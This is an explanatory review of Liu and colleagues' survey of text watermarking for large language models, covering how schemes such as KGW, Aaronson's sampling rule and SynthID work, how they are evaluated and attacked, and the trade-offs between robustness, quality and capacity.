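# Liu et al.'s survey of text watermarking in the era of large language models

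## What is the survey, and how does it classify watermarks?

Text watermarking hides a signal in text that a detector can find but a reader does not notice. It began as a way to protect the copyright of documents. Large language models gave it a second use. A company that watermarks everything its model writes can later tell that text from human writing.

*A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) brings the methods for both purposes into one classification. The team, from Tsinghua University and partner universities, posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv on 13 December 2023 and the final one on 2 August 2024. The later version adds work from the first half of 2024 and heavily revises the account of evaluation, according to the team's project page, *Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models*. ACM Computing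 Surveys, a journal of review articles, accepted the paper in August 2024 and published it as article 47 of volume 57, issue 2, with ten authors and 36 pages. The survey excludes watermarks carried by a model's weights or its embeddings (the lists of numbers with which a model represents text) rather than by the text itself.

The survey defines a watermark as a pair of algorithms. The generator A takes a text or a prompt x and a message w and returns marked text t, so that A(x, w) = t. The detector D takes any text and returns the message, D(t) = w, or indicates that there is none. The message can signal only that a watermark is present (zero-bit) or be a string of bits, such as a date or a user number (multi-bit). Liu and colleagues divide watermarking methods by whether the text existed before the watermark.

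### Marks added to existing text

The crudest methods change the text's format but not its words. EasyMark replaces the ordinary space (U+0020) with U+2004, a space of slightly different width. Normalising the spaces or retyping the passage removes the mark.

Lexical methods put the signal into word choice. A secret rule might let "big" stand for 0 and "large" for 1, and the generator swaps synonyms until the text encodes the message. But synonyms rarely fit every context, and a careless rule can change the meaning, as when "big sister" becomes "large sister". Syntactic methods change sentence structure instead. In 2001, Atallah and colleagues moved adverbial phrases, turned active sentences into passive ones and recast others in the form "it was the dog that barked", with each change carrying part of the message. Such rules depend on the grammar of one language, so each new language needs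 its own, and only a limited number of sentences in a text can be changed this way.

Abdelnabi and Fritz instead trained one neural network to rewrite a text so that it carries a message, and another to read the message back. The designer doesn't have to write rules, but nobody can inspect the rules the networks learn, and the rewriting can change the text's meaning.

### Marks that enter through the logits

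A language model offers more room for a watermark than a finished text, because at most points it could continue in many ways. Liu and colleagues classify watermarks for language models by whether the mark is added during training, logit generation, or token sampling. Training sets the model's parameters. When the model receives a prompt, it computes logits, one score for every token in a vocabulary of often 50,000 or more. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A sampling step then draws one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next token.

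The survey's reference point for the logits stage is KGW, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before each new token, the program hashes the preceding one, turning it into a repeatable but random-looking number. This number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list with a share γ of all tokens and a red list with the rest. The program adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, then applies softmax and samples as usual, so red tokens become less likely but remain possible.

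How much less likely red tokens become depends on entropy. Adding δ = 2 multiplies a green token's weight by e², or about 7.4. When many tokens are equally plausible and half of them are green, the model will pick a green one about 88 percent of the time. When one token is nearly certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack", the watermark has little effect. A red token with a probability of 99 percent still has a 93 percent probability even if all its rivals are green. Free prose is therefore easy to watermark, while code and memorised passages can hardly be watermarked at all.

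The detector needs the hash function and any secret key, but neither the model nor the prompt. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens, G, in a text of T tokens. Unmarked text should contain about γT of them. The z-score measures the excess in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a 200-token text contains 140 green tokens. Chance would give 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07, so z = 40 / 7.07 = 5.66. A 50-token text with 35 green tokens has the same 70 percent share, but chance would give 25, with a standard deviation of 3.54, so z is only 2.83. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which only the longer text exceeds. At this share of green tokens, a text needs just over 100 tokens to exceed it.

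Liu and colleagues write that, in tests, KGW showed a false positive rate below 0.003 percent and a false negative rate below 1 percent. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated the first figure from the detection threshold rather than measuring it, since about 0.003 percent of a normal distribution lies above z = 4. Their experiments used some 500 texts per setting, far too few to measure so small a rate. Their table of error rates shows no false positives, though the caption allows for one in a run. Even zero false positives in 500 texts would rule out only rates above roughly 0.6 percent at 95 percent confidence, and that is 200 times the calculated figure.

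The false negative figure did come from experiments, but it holds only for some settings. With ordinary sampling and a threshold of 4, the detector missed 0.6 percent of marked texts when δ was 2 and a quarter of the vocabulary was green. It missed 1.6 percent when δ was still 2 but half the vocabulary was green, and 27 percent when δ was 1 and a quarter was green.

The calculation itself may also be unreliable. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the z-test had false positive rates of 2.4 to 11.2 percent on 500 unmarked texts, consistently above the theoretical rates. One likely cause is that the same pair of words always gets the same colour, so a person who keeps repeating a phrase that happens to be green will produce green tokens at a much higher rate than expected by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues propose counting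 each repeated pair only once.

The survey sorts the work that followed KGW into five lines of improvement, the first of which, detectability, addresses this problem. The z-test assumes a normal curve, which is strictly correct only for infinitely long texts. Fernandez and colleagues replaced it with the exact binomial distribution. For the 50-token text above, the chance of 35 or more green tokens is about 1 in 430 under the normal curve and about 1 in 300 under the binomial. Liu and colleagues place the discrepancy at extremely low false-positive rates, below one in a million, but the measurements on 500 texts suggest that it matters at everyday thresholds too. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that even the binomial test is rigorous only if the program colours each token independently, whereas KGW fixes the size of the green list in advance.

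The second line of work concerns text quality. In *Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed watermarks that leave the model's output distribution unchanged when averaged over secret keys. One of their methods, γ-reweight, lays all tokens along a line in a key-dependent order, each as wide as its probability, then discards the first half and doubles the rest. Every token is as likely to land in the discarded half as in the doubled one, so its average probability stays the same. Another method, δ-reweight, uses the key to pick a point on the line and gives the token there a probability of 1. (This δ is unrelated to KGW's constant.) The guarantee holds for a whole text only if every step uses a fresh random choice, so the program skips the watermark whenever a context repeats.

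The survey's formula for an unbiased watermark is wrong, or at least loose. It requires the expected logits to equal the original logits, while Hu and colleagues require this of the expected probabilities. The two conditions differ because softmax is not linear. In KGW, for example, each token is green with probability γ over all keys, so the watermark raises every token's expected logit by the same amount, γδ. Softmax ignores a constant added to all logits, so γδ can be subtracted from each logit without changing KGW's output. KGW then satisfies the survey's condition exactly, although the survey correctly describes it as biased.

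If a model has a vocabulary of two tokens, one green and one red, and gives them probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, a watermark with δ = 2 raises the likelier token to 98.5 percent when it is green and lowers it to 54.9 percent when it is red. The average is 77 percent, down from 90, so the watermark is biased. Hu and colleagues' definition is the one to use for judging whether a watermark is unbiased.

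The third line of work concerns capacity, since KGW can only show that a mark is present. Fernandez and colleagues divide the tokens into 2ᵇ groups ("colours") instead of two, so the group that the generator promotes encodes b bits. Eight bits require 256 groups, and with that many, the signal for any one group grows weak.

The fourth line concerns robustness. KGW's weak point is that it relies on the preceding token, so changing one word also reshuffles the colours for the next. Zhao (2024), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, uses a single green list for the whole text, so an edit affects only the edited token. This makes the watermark less secret, because an observer with enough samples can work out which words are unusually frequent. *k-SemStamp* (2024) counts this exposure to reverse-engineering as a critical vulnerability.

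The last line of work is public verification. In KGW, anyone who can run the detector has what they need to forge the mark. Fairoze and colleagues use digital signatures instead. The provider signs with a private key, and anyone can check the result with a public one. Liu and colleagues caution that the check relies on features of the text that a forger can still exploit to some extent. So far, companies have mostly restricted detection. Anthropic now marks much of the text its model Claude writes, but most people cannot test for the mark, as Stellman (2026) explains in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic lists who may apply for access, including regulators, news media, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and promises to widen access over time.

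### Marks that enter through sampling

A sampling watermark leaves the logits unchanged and replaces the random draw with one that a secret key determines. The distinction between this group and the previous one is slight. The survey classifies Hu and colleagues' δ-reweight as a logits watermark, but it is effectively a sampling rule because the key alone determines the next token.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, devised the best-known rule in 2022, and his colleague Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype. For every token j in the vocabulary, a pseudorandom function computes a number rⱼ between 0 and 1 from the key and the last few tokens. If pⱼ is the probability that the model assigns to the token, the program picks the token with the largest value of rⱼ raised to the power 1/pⱼ. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and their numbers are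 0.5 and 0.8, the values are 0.37 and 0.48, so the program picks the less likely token. Over many random draws, though, it picks each token at a rate equal to the token's probability, so a user without the key notices nothing.

The detector recomputes r for each token in the text, without needing the model's probabilities. These numbers average one half in unmarked text but are higher in marked text, because a large r made a token more likely to be chosen. Aaronson reported in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that a few hundred tokens gave a reasonable signal and that inserting or deleting a few words did little to weaken it, but that a paraphrase by another model would defeat the scheme.

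Liu and colleagues also object that, with the key fixed, the same prompt produces the same text every time. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, avoid this with a secret list of random numbers far longer than any single response. For each response, the program starts at a random place in the list and uses up one entry per token. The detector isn't given the starting place, so it slides the text along the list to find the best fit. It measures the fit with a form of edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate two sequences. A deleted word then adds one edit to the count instead of misaligning everything after it.

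The detector judges whether a fit is better than chance by repeating the search with freshly drawn lists and counting how often one of them fits at least as well as the real one. This gives a valid p-value for a text of any length without assuming a normal distribution, but the computation grows with the length of the text multiplied by the length of the list. On OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, two models that simply continue a text, Kuditipudi and colleagues detected the mark from 35 tokens after random edits to between 40 and 50 percent of them. On Alpaca-7B, which follows instructions and has less freedom in its answers, they detected the mark at the same level in only about a quarter of responses, with a median length of around 100 tokens. Their term "distortion-free" applies to a single response, and to several responses together only if they do not reuse the same stretch of the list.

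Both methods attach the signal to individual tokens, which rewording replaces. *SemStamp* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attaches it to the meaning of whole sentences. An encoder turns each sentence into an embedding, a point in a space where sentences of similar meaning lie close together. In the paper's experiments, three random planes divide this space into eight regions, and the region of the previous sentence determines which two are valid for the next. The model writes candidate sentences until one lands in a valid region, far enough from its edges, or until it reaches a maximum number of tries. Because a quarter of the regions are valid, this takes about four candidates per sentence if all regions are equally likely, and more when the program also rejects candidates near an edge.

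Detection again uses a z-score, but counts sentences instead of tokens. Six sentences, all in valid regions, give z = 4.24. The survey criticizes the use of random planes because they can separate two sentences that mean nearly the same thing. To address this, *k-SemStamp* groups sentences by similarity before it assigns regions. It learns these groups from texts in one domain, so the watermark is somewhat less robust when the encoder was trained on another.

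In 2024, Liu and colleagues described research on sampling-based watermarks as limited. These watermarks have since become the most widely used kind in commercial products. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson writes that Claude's watermark derives from Google's SynthID, which is used in the Gemini text models, and that SynthID derives from his own 2022 proposal. Deployment has also blurred the survey's first distinction, between existing text and text that a model writes. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), the detector for Claude's watermark may respond to text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread, formatted or translated.

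### Marks that enter through training

All the methods for language models so far depend on code that runs beside the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers controls that code. But if it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can delete the few lines that add δ or use the key, and the model will then write unmarked text. Liu and colleagues conclude that the mark has to be in the parameters for open-weight models.

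Trigger-based watermarks appear only in response to particular inputs. With CoProtector, the owner of a code dataset adds altered examples to it, so that a model trained on the dataset produces faulty code whenever the trigger appears. The owner can then test a suspect model for unauthorised use of the data. CodeMark does the same with rewritings that keep the code working. Neither method helps with an ordinary essay or news article, because the prompt didn't contain the trigger.

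Global marks are meant to appear in everything the model writes. Gu and colleagues trained models to imitate a watermark such as KGW, either by matching a marked model's probabilities at each step or by learning from a large body of marked text. The trained model then produces a surplus of green tokens without a program adding δ, and the usual detector still applies. Xu and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, with the detector's output as the reward. Both approaches are somewhat less predictable than a rule applied at every token, because the model learns its mark from examples and the mark may be less stable on text unlike them.

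## How does it say a watermark should be judged, and against which attacks?

Liu and colleagues judge a watermark by how reliably a detector finds it, how much it harms the text, and how well it survives changes. They treat detection as the easiest requirement to meet and give more weight to the other two.

### Detection

Researchers typically test a detector on equal numbers of watermarked and human-written texts. They then report the false positive rate, the false negative rate and often the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that carry the watermark) with recall (the share of watermarked texts that the detector flags). Liu and colleagues consider false positives the more serious error. If a detector flags a student's own essay, the student may be accused of cheating, while missing a watermarked text has the same result as having no watermark.

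Testing a detector on equal numbers of watermarked and unwatermarked texts makes it look better than it would in use. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, give the example of a platform that screens a million documents, of which one in a thousand carries a watermark. A detector that catches 90 percent of watermarked documents and has a false positive rate of 0.1 percent will flag about 900 watermarked documents and 999 unwatermarked ones, so only 47.4 percent of its flags are correct. On a balanced test set, 99.9 percent of the same detector's flags would be correct. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, a common choice in research, fewer than one in ten flags on the platform would be correct.

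F1 scores also depend on the threshold. Some studies fix the false positive rate at 1 or 10 percent, while others report the best F1 score over all thresholds. The second practice compares methods more fairly, but it chooses the threshold using the correct labels, which aren't available in real use.

*TextSeal* (2026) used a million unmarked Wikipedia passages to check low false positive rates. *VOW* (2026) reports a test in which SelfHash, a variant of KGW, flagged 136 unmarked texts at a threshold that allowed for 10. Even an accurate false positive rate for human writing doesn't cover a draft that a person wrote and a model edited, because such text is only partly marked. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) found few published error rates for these mixed drafts.

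For watermarks that carry a message, the usual measure is bit accuracy, the share of bits that the detector recovers correctly. Random guessing gets about half the bits right, and even a high bit accuracy can leave errors in the message. With 95 percent bit accuracy and independent errors, a 32-bit user number is recovered without errors only about 19 percent of the time, unless the message includes error correction.

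Liu and colleagues also want future studies to report watermark size, the length of text that a detector needs. In *Mark My Words*, Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) find the shortest opening stretch of each marked text that the detector flags at a 2 percent false positive rate, then take the median, so half the texts need at least that much. Testing successive stretches gives unmarked text many chances to cross the threshold by luck, so a detector that worked this way would wrongly flag more than 2 percent of unmarked texts unless its operator set a stricter threshold.

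According to the survey, detecting KGW's watermark takes less text than detecting Aaronson's or that of Kuditipudi and colleagues. Piet and colleagues found this at low and medium temperatures, but Aaronson's method did slightly better at temperature 1. Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one.

### Quality

When a watermark alters an existing text, researchers can compare the result with the original. BLEU counts the word sequences that the two texts share, so it penalises a good synonym as heavily as a bad one. METEOR also matches synonyms and inflected forms, but it still compares wording. Semantic similarity scores compare the texts' embeddings, but one small word may reverse a sentence's meaning while barely changing its embedding. Some studies therefore add an entailment test, in which a model judges whether one text follows from the other.

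Text that a model writes from a prompt has no original, since the same prompt can lead to many good answers. Most studies measure its perplexity instead, usually with a larger model than the one that wrote it. If the larger model assigns the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

A text in which every token had a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Low perplexity suggests fluent prose, but repetition can also lower it, because a language model assigns a high probability to a sentence that has already appeared twice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, and Piet and colleagues rejected perplexity because of it. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) points out that overconfident text with factual errors can also score well.

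Estimates of how much harm watermarks do have changed with the measure used. *WaterSearch* (2025) reports that early tests with perplexity suggested little harm, while later ones with judge models and practical tasks found noticeable losses. A judge model grades or compares answers as a human rater would, but it tends to favour long answers and its own output. Human raters are generally more accurate, but they are expensive and also make mistakes.

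Scores on practical tasks such as translation and summarisation mostly compare the output with a reference text, so they undervalue good alternatives. Code is a stricter test because one wrong token can stop a program from working, but comparing it with a reference solution also penalises programs that solve the problem another way. Pass@k avoids this by measuring the chance that at least one of k attempts passes a set of tests, though it misses errors the tests don't cover. In Piet and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3-8B passed 17.5 percent of a set of programming tests without a watermark, and 11 percent with KGW at the settings that suited prose. The detector found the watermark in only 40 percent of the programs.

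A watermark can also leave each answer intact but make a model's answers more alike. The survey lists four measures of diversity, and its formula for one of them, log diversity, is upside down:

−log(1 − ∏(1 − uₙ))

Here uₙ is the share of n-word sequences that are unique. A text without repetition has uₙ = 1 for every n and scores 0, while a very repetitive text scores high. The formula works if uₙ is instead the share of repeated sequences.

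None of the four measures, as the survey defines them, compares several answers to the same prompt. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks*, compared 100 answers to each of 100 prompts. Aaronson's method gives the same response each time a prompt is repeated, which tests of single answers miss. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark*, drew 1,000 answers to each of ten prompts. The method of Kuditipudi and colleagues barely changed perplexity when each prompt appeared once, but with repeated prompts it shifted the average perplexity per prompt by 2.0, about as much as KGW with δ = 2.

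### Attacks

Liu and colleagues divide attacks by whether the attacker tries to discover the watermark's rule. In an untargeted attack, someone changes a marked text, perhaps without knowing it is marked. In a targeted attack, someone studies marked text to work out how the watermark was added.

The smallest untargeted attacks replace characters with lookalikes. This can destroy a watermark made of special space characters, and it disturbs other watermarks by changing how the text splits into tokens. A detector can undo much of the damage by restoring the standard characters first.

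An attacker can alter the text more deeply by inserting, deleting or replacing words. The survey describes deletion as the most effective of the three against marks in existing text. Removing fewer than 10 percent of the words has little effect, while removing more than 30 percent can erase the mark. Both thresholds come from a single study of a synonym-based watermark, so they are only a rough guide to other methods. Deleting over 30 percent of the words also removes some of the text's meaning. A user can also prompt the model to alter the text as it writes. This attack depends on how well the model follows instructions, and it fails against marks that do not rely on preceding tokens.

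Paraphrasing changes a whole document without much loss of quality. Watermarks that depend on meaning, or on few preceding tokens, survive this better than others. People usually paraphrase more thoroughly than models do. If the paraphrasing model has a strong watermark of its own, the new watermark can replace the old one. Translation defeats nearly all the methods the survey covers.

Dilution surrounds an unchanged marked passage with human writing. Liu and colleagues report that when marked text makes up only 10 percent of a document, dilution usually weakens detection more than paraphrasing does. At 25 percent, the effect is comparable to that of some paraphrases. KGW's z-score shows why. If the 200-token passage with 140 green tokens (z = 5.66) is part of a 2,000-token document, the document should contain about 1,040 green tokens, compared with 1,000 expected by chance, and z drops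 to 1.79. In an 800-token document, z is 2.83, well below the threshold of 4. A detector that examines one stretch at a time can still find the passage, but each additional stretch adds to the risk of a false positive.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also attack a watermark trained into them, since even a little fine-tuning can remove it.

Most targeted attacks in the survey try to work out KGW's green lists. An attacker who infers enough of the rule behind them can remove the watermark from a text or forge it, making a person's writing look machine-generated. The survey cites one attack that forged watermarks successfully in over 80 percent of cases. Simple comparisons of word frequency work when the green list depends on one preceding token or none, but struggle with longer windows of preceding tokens. An attacker can also train a model to imitate the watermark, as Gu and colleagues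 did. This has worked for KGW, Aaronson's method and that of Kuditipudi and colleagues, but only with fairly short windows.

### The two summary tables

The survey summarizes these findings in two tables. One lists which methods researchers have tested with each quality measure, and which of those methods preserved quality. The other does the same for attacks and robustness. According to the captions, the verdicts in both tables are based on the analysis in the studies that ran the tests. Those studies differ in their models, text lengths, watermark strengths and standards of success, and in many of them researchers were evaluating a method they had just designed. The tables are therefore useful for looking up who tested what, but not for ranking the methods.

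KGW's entries in the survey's table are consistent only if each row is read as a separate experiment. KGW preserves quality in text completion when measured by perplexity, as do almost all of the fourteen methods in that row, but it is not listed among the methods that preserve quality in summarisation, code completion, long-form question answering, knowledge questions or instruction following. The last four of these rows contain the methods and measures of a single benchmark, WaterBench, which used unusually strong watermarks.

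### Benchmarks with common conditions

*WaterBench* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) adjusted four watermarks of the KGW family until the detector found each in about 95 percent of marked texts. It then measured quality at those settings on nine tasks, from questions with two- or three-word answers to long summaries and open-ended instructions. Average scores fell by 60 to 73 percent on two models, Llama2-7B-chat and InternLM-7B. At a detection rate of 70 percent, the loss on Llama2 was 31 to 49 percent. The worst watermark at this lower strength scored 14.5, while the best at the higher strength scored 11.2, so a comparison at unequal strengths can easily favour the wrong method. Matching detection rates still did not make the conditions quite equal, because at the higher strength on Llama2 the detector wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of unmarked texts for Zhao's watermark, against 0.1 percent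 for the best of the others.

Piet and colleagues object that a detector can only find a mark in fewer than ten tokens if the watermark is strong enough to ruin the text. Their benchmark, *Mark My Words*, instead limits the loss of quality to 1 percent, as rated by a judge model, and compares how much text the detector needs. They tested more than 1,200 combinations of methods and settings and found that KGW needed about 60 tokens on Llama 2. KGW seems to ruin text in *WaterBench* but looks harmless in *Mark My Words*, mainly because *WaterBench* includes very short answers. *Mark My Words* is the better guide for ordinary prose, but its summary robustness score leaves out paraphrasing, even though paraphrasing and translation were the most effective attacks in its tests.

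The survey describes a third benchmark, WaterJudge, as a comparison of watermarking schemes by F1 score. *WaterJudge* (Molenda, Liusie and Gales, 2024) actually compares many settings of one scheme, KGW, and uses F0.5, which gives precision more weight than recall. A judge model estimates the probability that the marked output is better than the unmarked one, with 0.5 meaning no difference. At the most extreme settings, this probability fell to 0.28 for summaries by BART, a model with 0.4 billion parameters, but only to 0.44 for Zephyr, which has 7.2 billion. Perplexity ranked the settings much as a dedicated quality evaluator did, with a correlation of 0.92, against 0.99 for the judge model. So perplexity, despite its flaws, can help to compare strengths of one watermark on one system.

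Wu and colleagues tested nine watermarks with the same models, datasets and edits. They did not set the watermarks to equal strength, but four of them, including MCmark, an unbiased watermark from 2025, start from similar detection rates. The percentages are the share of marked texts the detector found at a 1 percent false positive rate.

| Watermark | Unedited | 10% of tokens replaced | Paraphrased | Perplexity of summaries (unmarked: 6.39) |
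|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, δ = 2 | 96.6% | 91.7% | 1.4% | 8.37 |
| Zhao's single green list, δ = 2 | 97.9% | 99.2% | 58.9% | 8.28 |
| SynthID | 97.3% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 6.37 |
| MCmark, 10 groups | 97.1% | 96.1% | 5.1% | 6.39 |

The survey's table of attacks lists both KGW and Zhao's method as robust to paraphrasing. Here the detector found one of these watermarks in about 1 percent of paraphrased texts and the other in 59 percent. Wu and colleagues prefer to test with random replacement because results vary much more after paraphrasing. Paraphrasing counts for only a fifth of their overall robustness score. But few people replace words at random, so the results for each attack are more useful than the overall score.

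In their *Unified Framework*, Gloaguen and colleagues deal with unequal strength by testing each watermark over a range of strengths, with the same model, prompts and hashing. Each method did best on the measure its design optimises, so a ranking depends on the chosen measure even when all other conditions are equal. KGW was the easiest to detect for a given KL divergence, which measures how far a watermark shifts next-token probabilities. A scheme designed around perplexity was the easiest to detect for a given perplexity. When the researchers held detection at 95 percent, methods with better text quality tended to give less varied answers.

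A shared false positive rate can also be misleading. Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026) illustrate this in *AutoMark* with a deliberately naive watermark. A secret key sorts the vocabulary into a hundred classes, and the detector flags any text whose last token belongs to the first class. Averaged over all keys, the false positive rate is at most 1 percent. But if a key puts the full stop in the first class, the detector will flag most human writing.

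*AutoMark* therefore checks how many keys exceed the stated false-positive rate. It also reports each method's worst result over five keys, both on unedited text and after word deletion, synonym replacement, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. The tested versions of Aaronson's method and SynthID failed the check, so their measured robustness was slightly too high. Of these evaluations, *AutoMark* comes closest to answering the objection to the survey's tables, because it compares methods under the same rules for false positives, texts and edits. But its main comparison uses a single 8-billion-parameter model to answer English questions, and it covers neither KGW nor targeted attacks.

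## Why does it say that robustness costs text quality?

A watermark survives editing only if enough of its signal remains. Liu and colleagues write that designers usually ensure this by strengthening the watermark, which changes the text more and may make it worse. Designers can also repeat the signal in additional text, but this makes answers long and repetitive. Liu and colleagues describe the conflict between robustness and text quality as typical rather than inevitable, and suggest that using more computing time for generation or detection might ease it.

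### What a stronger mark buys

Suppose KGW marks a 200-token text, half the vocabulary is green, and all tokens are equally likely before the watermark is applied. With δ = 1, on average e/(e + 1), or 73 percent, of the tokens will be green, and the expected z-score is 6.5. With δ = 2, 88 percent will be green, and the expected z-score is 10.8. Suppose someone then edits the text so that only 60 percent of the tokens still carry the signal, while the rest are green half the time. The expected z-scores fall to 3.9 and 6.5, so only the one for δ = 2 is still above the threshold of 4.

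The price is a larger departure from the model's own probabilities. If a share g of the tokens is green, the KL divergence per token is

g ln(2g) + (1 − g) ln(2(1 − g))

The divergence is 0.11 nats for δ = 1 and 0.33 for δ = 2. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.) Raising δ from 1 to 2 therefore increases the z-score by 65 percent but roughly triples the divergence. Gloaguen and colleagues proved that KGW's rule yields the most green tokens for a given divergence, so a different way of favouring green tokens would not improve this trade-off.

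The example assumes that all tokens are equally likely. In real text, some are much more likely than others, so the same δ produces fewer green tokens. Divergence also measures how much the probabilities change, rather than the harm to text quality. When all tokens are equally likely, choosing mostly green ones doesn't change the perplexity the model assigns to the text. According to the first version of the survey, KGW doesn't affect perplexity when entropy is very high or very low. The harm occurs in between, where several words are possible but some fit better than others.

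Strengthening the watermark also helps only up to a point. Even if the program banned red tokens altogether, the expected z-score for 200 tokens would be only 14.1, and the detector would, on average, miss the watermark once fewer than 28 percent of the tokens kept their signal. A thorough paraphrase can leave less than that. None of the watermarks tested in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) withstood paraphrasing, even at higher strengths.

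### Room for messages and for errors

In the fourth version of the survey, Liu and colleagues gave a more general reason for the conflict. Only some of the texts a model could write in reply to a prompt are good enough, and the watermark can use only those. If the watermark can carry several messages, those messages must share the acceptable texts. If it must survive editing, each message also needs a safety margin of similar texts that the detector reads as the same message.

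A passage with ten places where either of two words will do has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible texts, enough for 10 bits if each text stands for a different message. But then changing a single word turns one message into another. To correct any one-word change, the detector must reserve 11 texts for each message, its own and the ten that differ from it by one word. At most 93 messages then fit, or 6 whole bits. If two of the ten choices would harm the passage and are left out, only 256 texts remain. Each message now needs nine of them, so at most 28 messages fit, or 4 whole bits. Standard error-correcting codes achieve both the 6 bits and the 4 bits.

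The argument proves a limit on how much information a code can carry, given a set of acceptable texts and a number of errors to correct. It doesn't show how much a zero-bit mark must reduce quality, and in this example the mark doesn't have to reduce it at all. Suppose the secret key picks one of the 1,024 texts at random and the model writes it. The detector flags that text and the ten texts one word away from it. The mark then survives any single change, and everything the model writes is acceptable. The drawback is a higher false positive rate, because the detector will flag an unmarked text with a probability of 11 in 1,024, or 1.1 percent. In a longer text with 200 free choices, the detector could tolerate 60 changes and still flag fewer than one unmarked text in 100 million.

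Real choices are seldom so free. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, calculate the lowest miss rate that any zero-bit watermark can achieve on unedited text. If α is the permitted false positive rate and P(x) is the probability that the marked model writes the text x, then

lowest miss rate = Σ max(P(x) − α, 0)

where the sum runs over all texts, and the designer may choose any P that stays within a set distance of the original model. The formula follows from the fact that a person might write any given text. The detector may therefore accept that text for at most a share α of all keys, and whatever probability the model gives it beyond α goes undetected.

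In the paper's example, α is 1/4 and a model can write three texts, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The first exceeds α by 1/4 and the second by 1/12, a total of 1/3, so even the best watermark misses a third of the marked texts. Allowing distortion improves detection here: if the designer shifts a probability of 1/12 from the first text to the third, the miss rate falls to a quarter. At a more realistic α of 1 percent, the limit matters only when a single complete answer has a probability above 1 percent, which is common for short factual answers but not for a page of prose. The formula therefore allows perfect detection of long, varied texts without any distortion. He et al. prove that such watermarks exist for whole texts, but building one that works token by token is a separate problem. They leave paraphrasing to future work.

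The limit is stricter when the watermark carries a message. In a companion paper, *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) require that neither the text nor the key alone reveal the message. They show that m possible messages must then share the permitted false positive rate, so α/m replaces α in the formula. With the 1,024 equally likely texts and a false positive rate of 1 percent, the watermark can carry one of at most ten messages without errors, or 3 whole bits, even if nobody edits the text. The earlier figure of 10 bits ignored false positives; at that capacity, every unmarked text would seem to carry a message.

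### The other four trade-offs

The final version of the survey names four more trade-offs, including one between text length, robustness and capacity. This trade-off comes from dividing a text among the bits of a message. If a 200-token text with δ = 2 carries eight bits in separate stretches, each bit has 25 tokens and an expected z-score of 3.8, compared with 10.8 for the whole text. If only 60 percent of the tokens keep their signal, the score per bit drops to 2.3. Doubling the text's length would raise these scores by 41 percent.

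The remaining three depend largely on window size. When a token's colour depends on the h preceding tokens, its signal survives only if all h + 1 tokens stay unchanged. If someone replaces a random share ρ of the tokens, the expected z-score is therefore multiplied by a factor of (1 − ρ)ʰ⁺¹. *TANGO* (2026) proves the equivalent rule for a watermark designed for diffusion language models, which can fill in tokens out of order. The table applies this factor to the 200-token example with 10 percent of the tokens replaced.

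| Window size | Possible green lists (vocabulary of 50,000) | Expected z, δ = 1 | Expected z, δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 5.3 | 8.7 |
| 4 | about 6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.9 | 6.4 |

With a window of four tokens, replacing one token in ten is enough to cause the loss assumed in the first example. But a long window also makes the watermark harder to forge, because an attacker has to work out far more green lists. Some versions of KGW reduce this conflict between resisting edits and resisting forgery by letting a single token in the window, the one with the lowest number in the vocabulary, decide the colours. Edits to the other tokens then matter less, but an attacker again has at most 50,000 lists to learn.

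A shorter window also makes the watermark more robust but the text less diverse, because the same contexts recur more often and the watermark favours the same continuations each time. The first version of the survey reported that a stronger watermark reduces diversity when the window is short but increases it when the window is long. The method of Kuditipudi and colleagues, which uses a fixed list of random numbers, is less affected by this trade-off. However, its detector is slow, and Liu and colleagues suggest that detection time should perhaps be part of the trade-off.

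The last conflict is between resisting forgery and detecting copied models. A company may train a model on the answers of a competitor's model. If those answers carry a watermark with a simple rule, the new model can learn it, and its output will reveal the copying. But attackers can also learn a simple rule and use it to forge or remove the watermark. A complex rule, such as one with a long window, resists these attacks but is less likely to pass into the copy.

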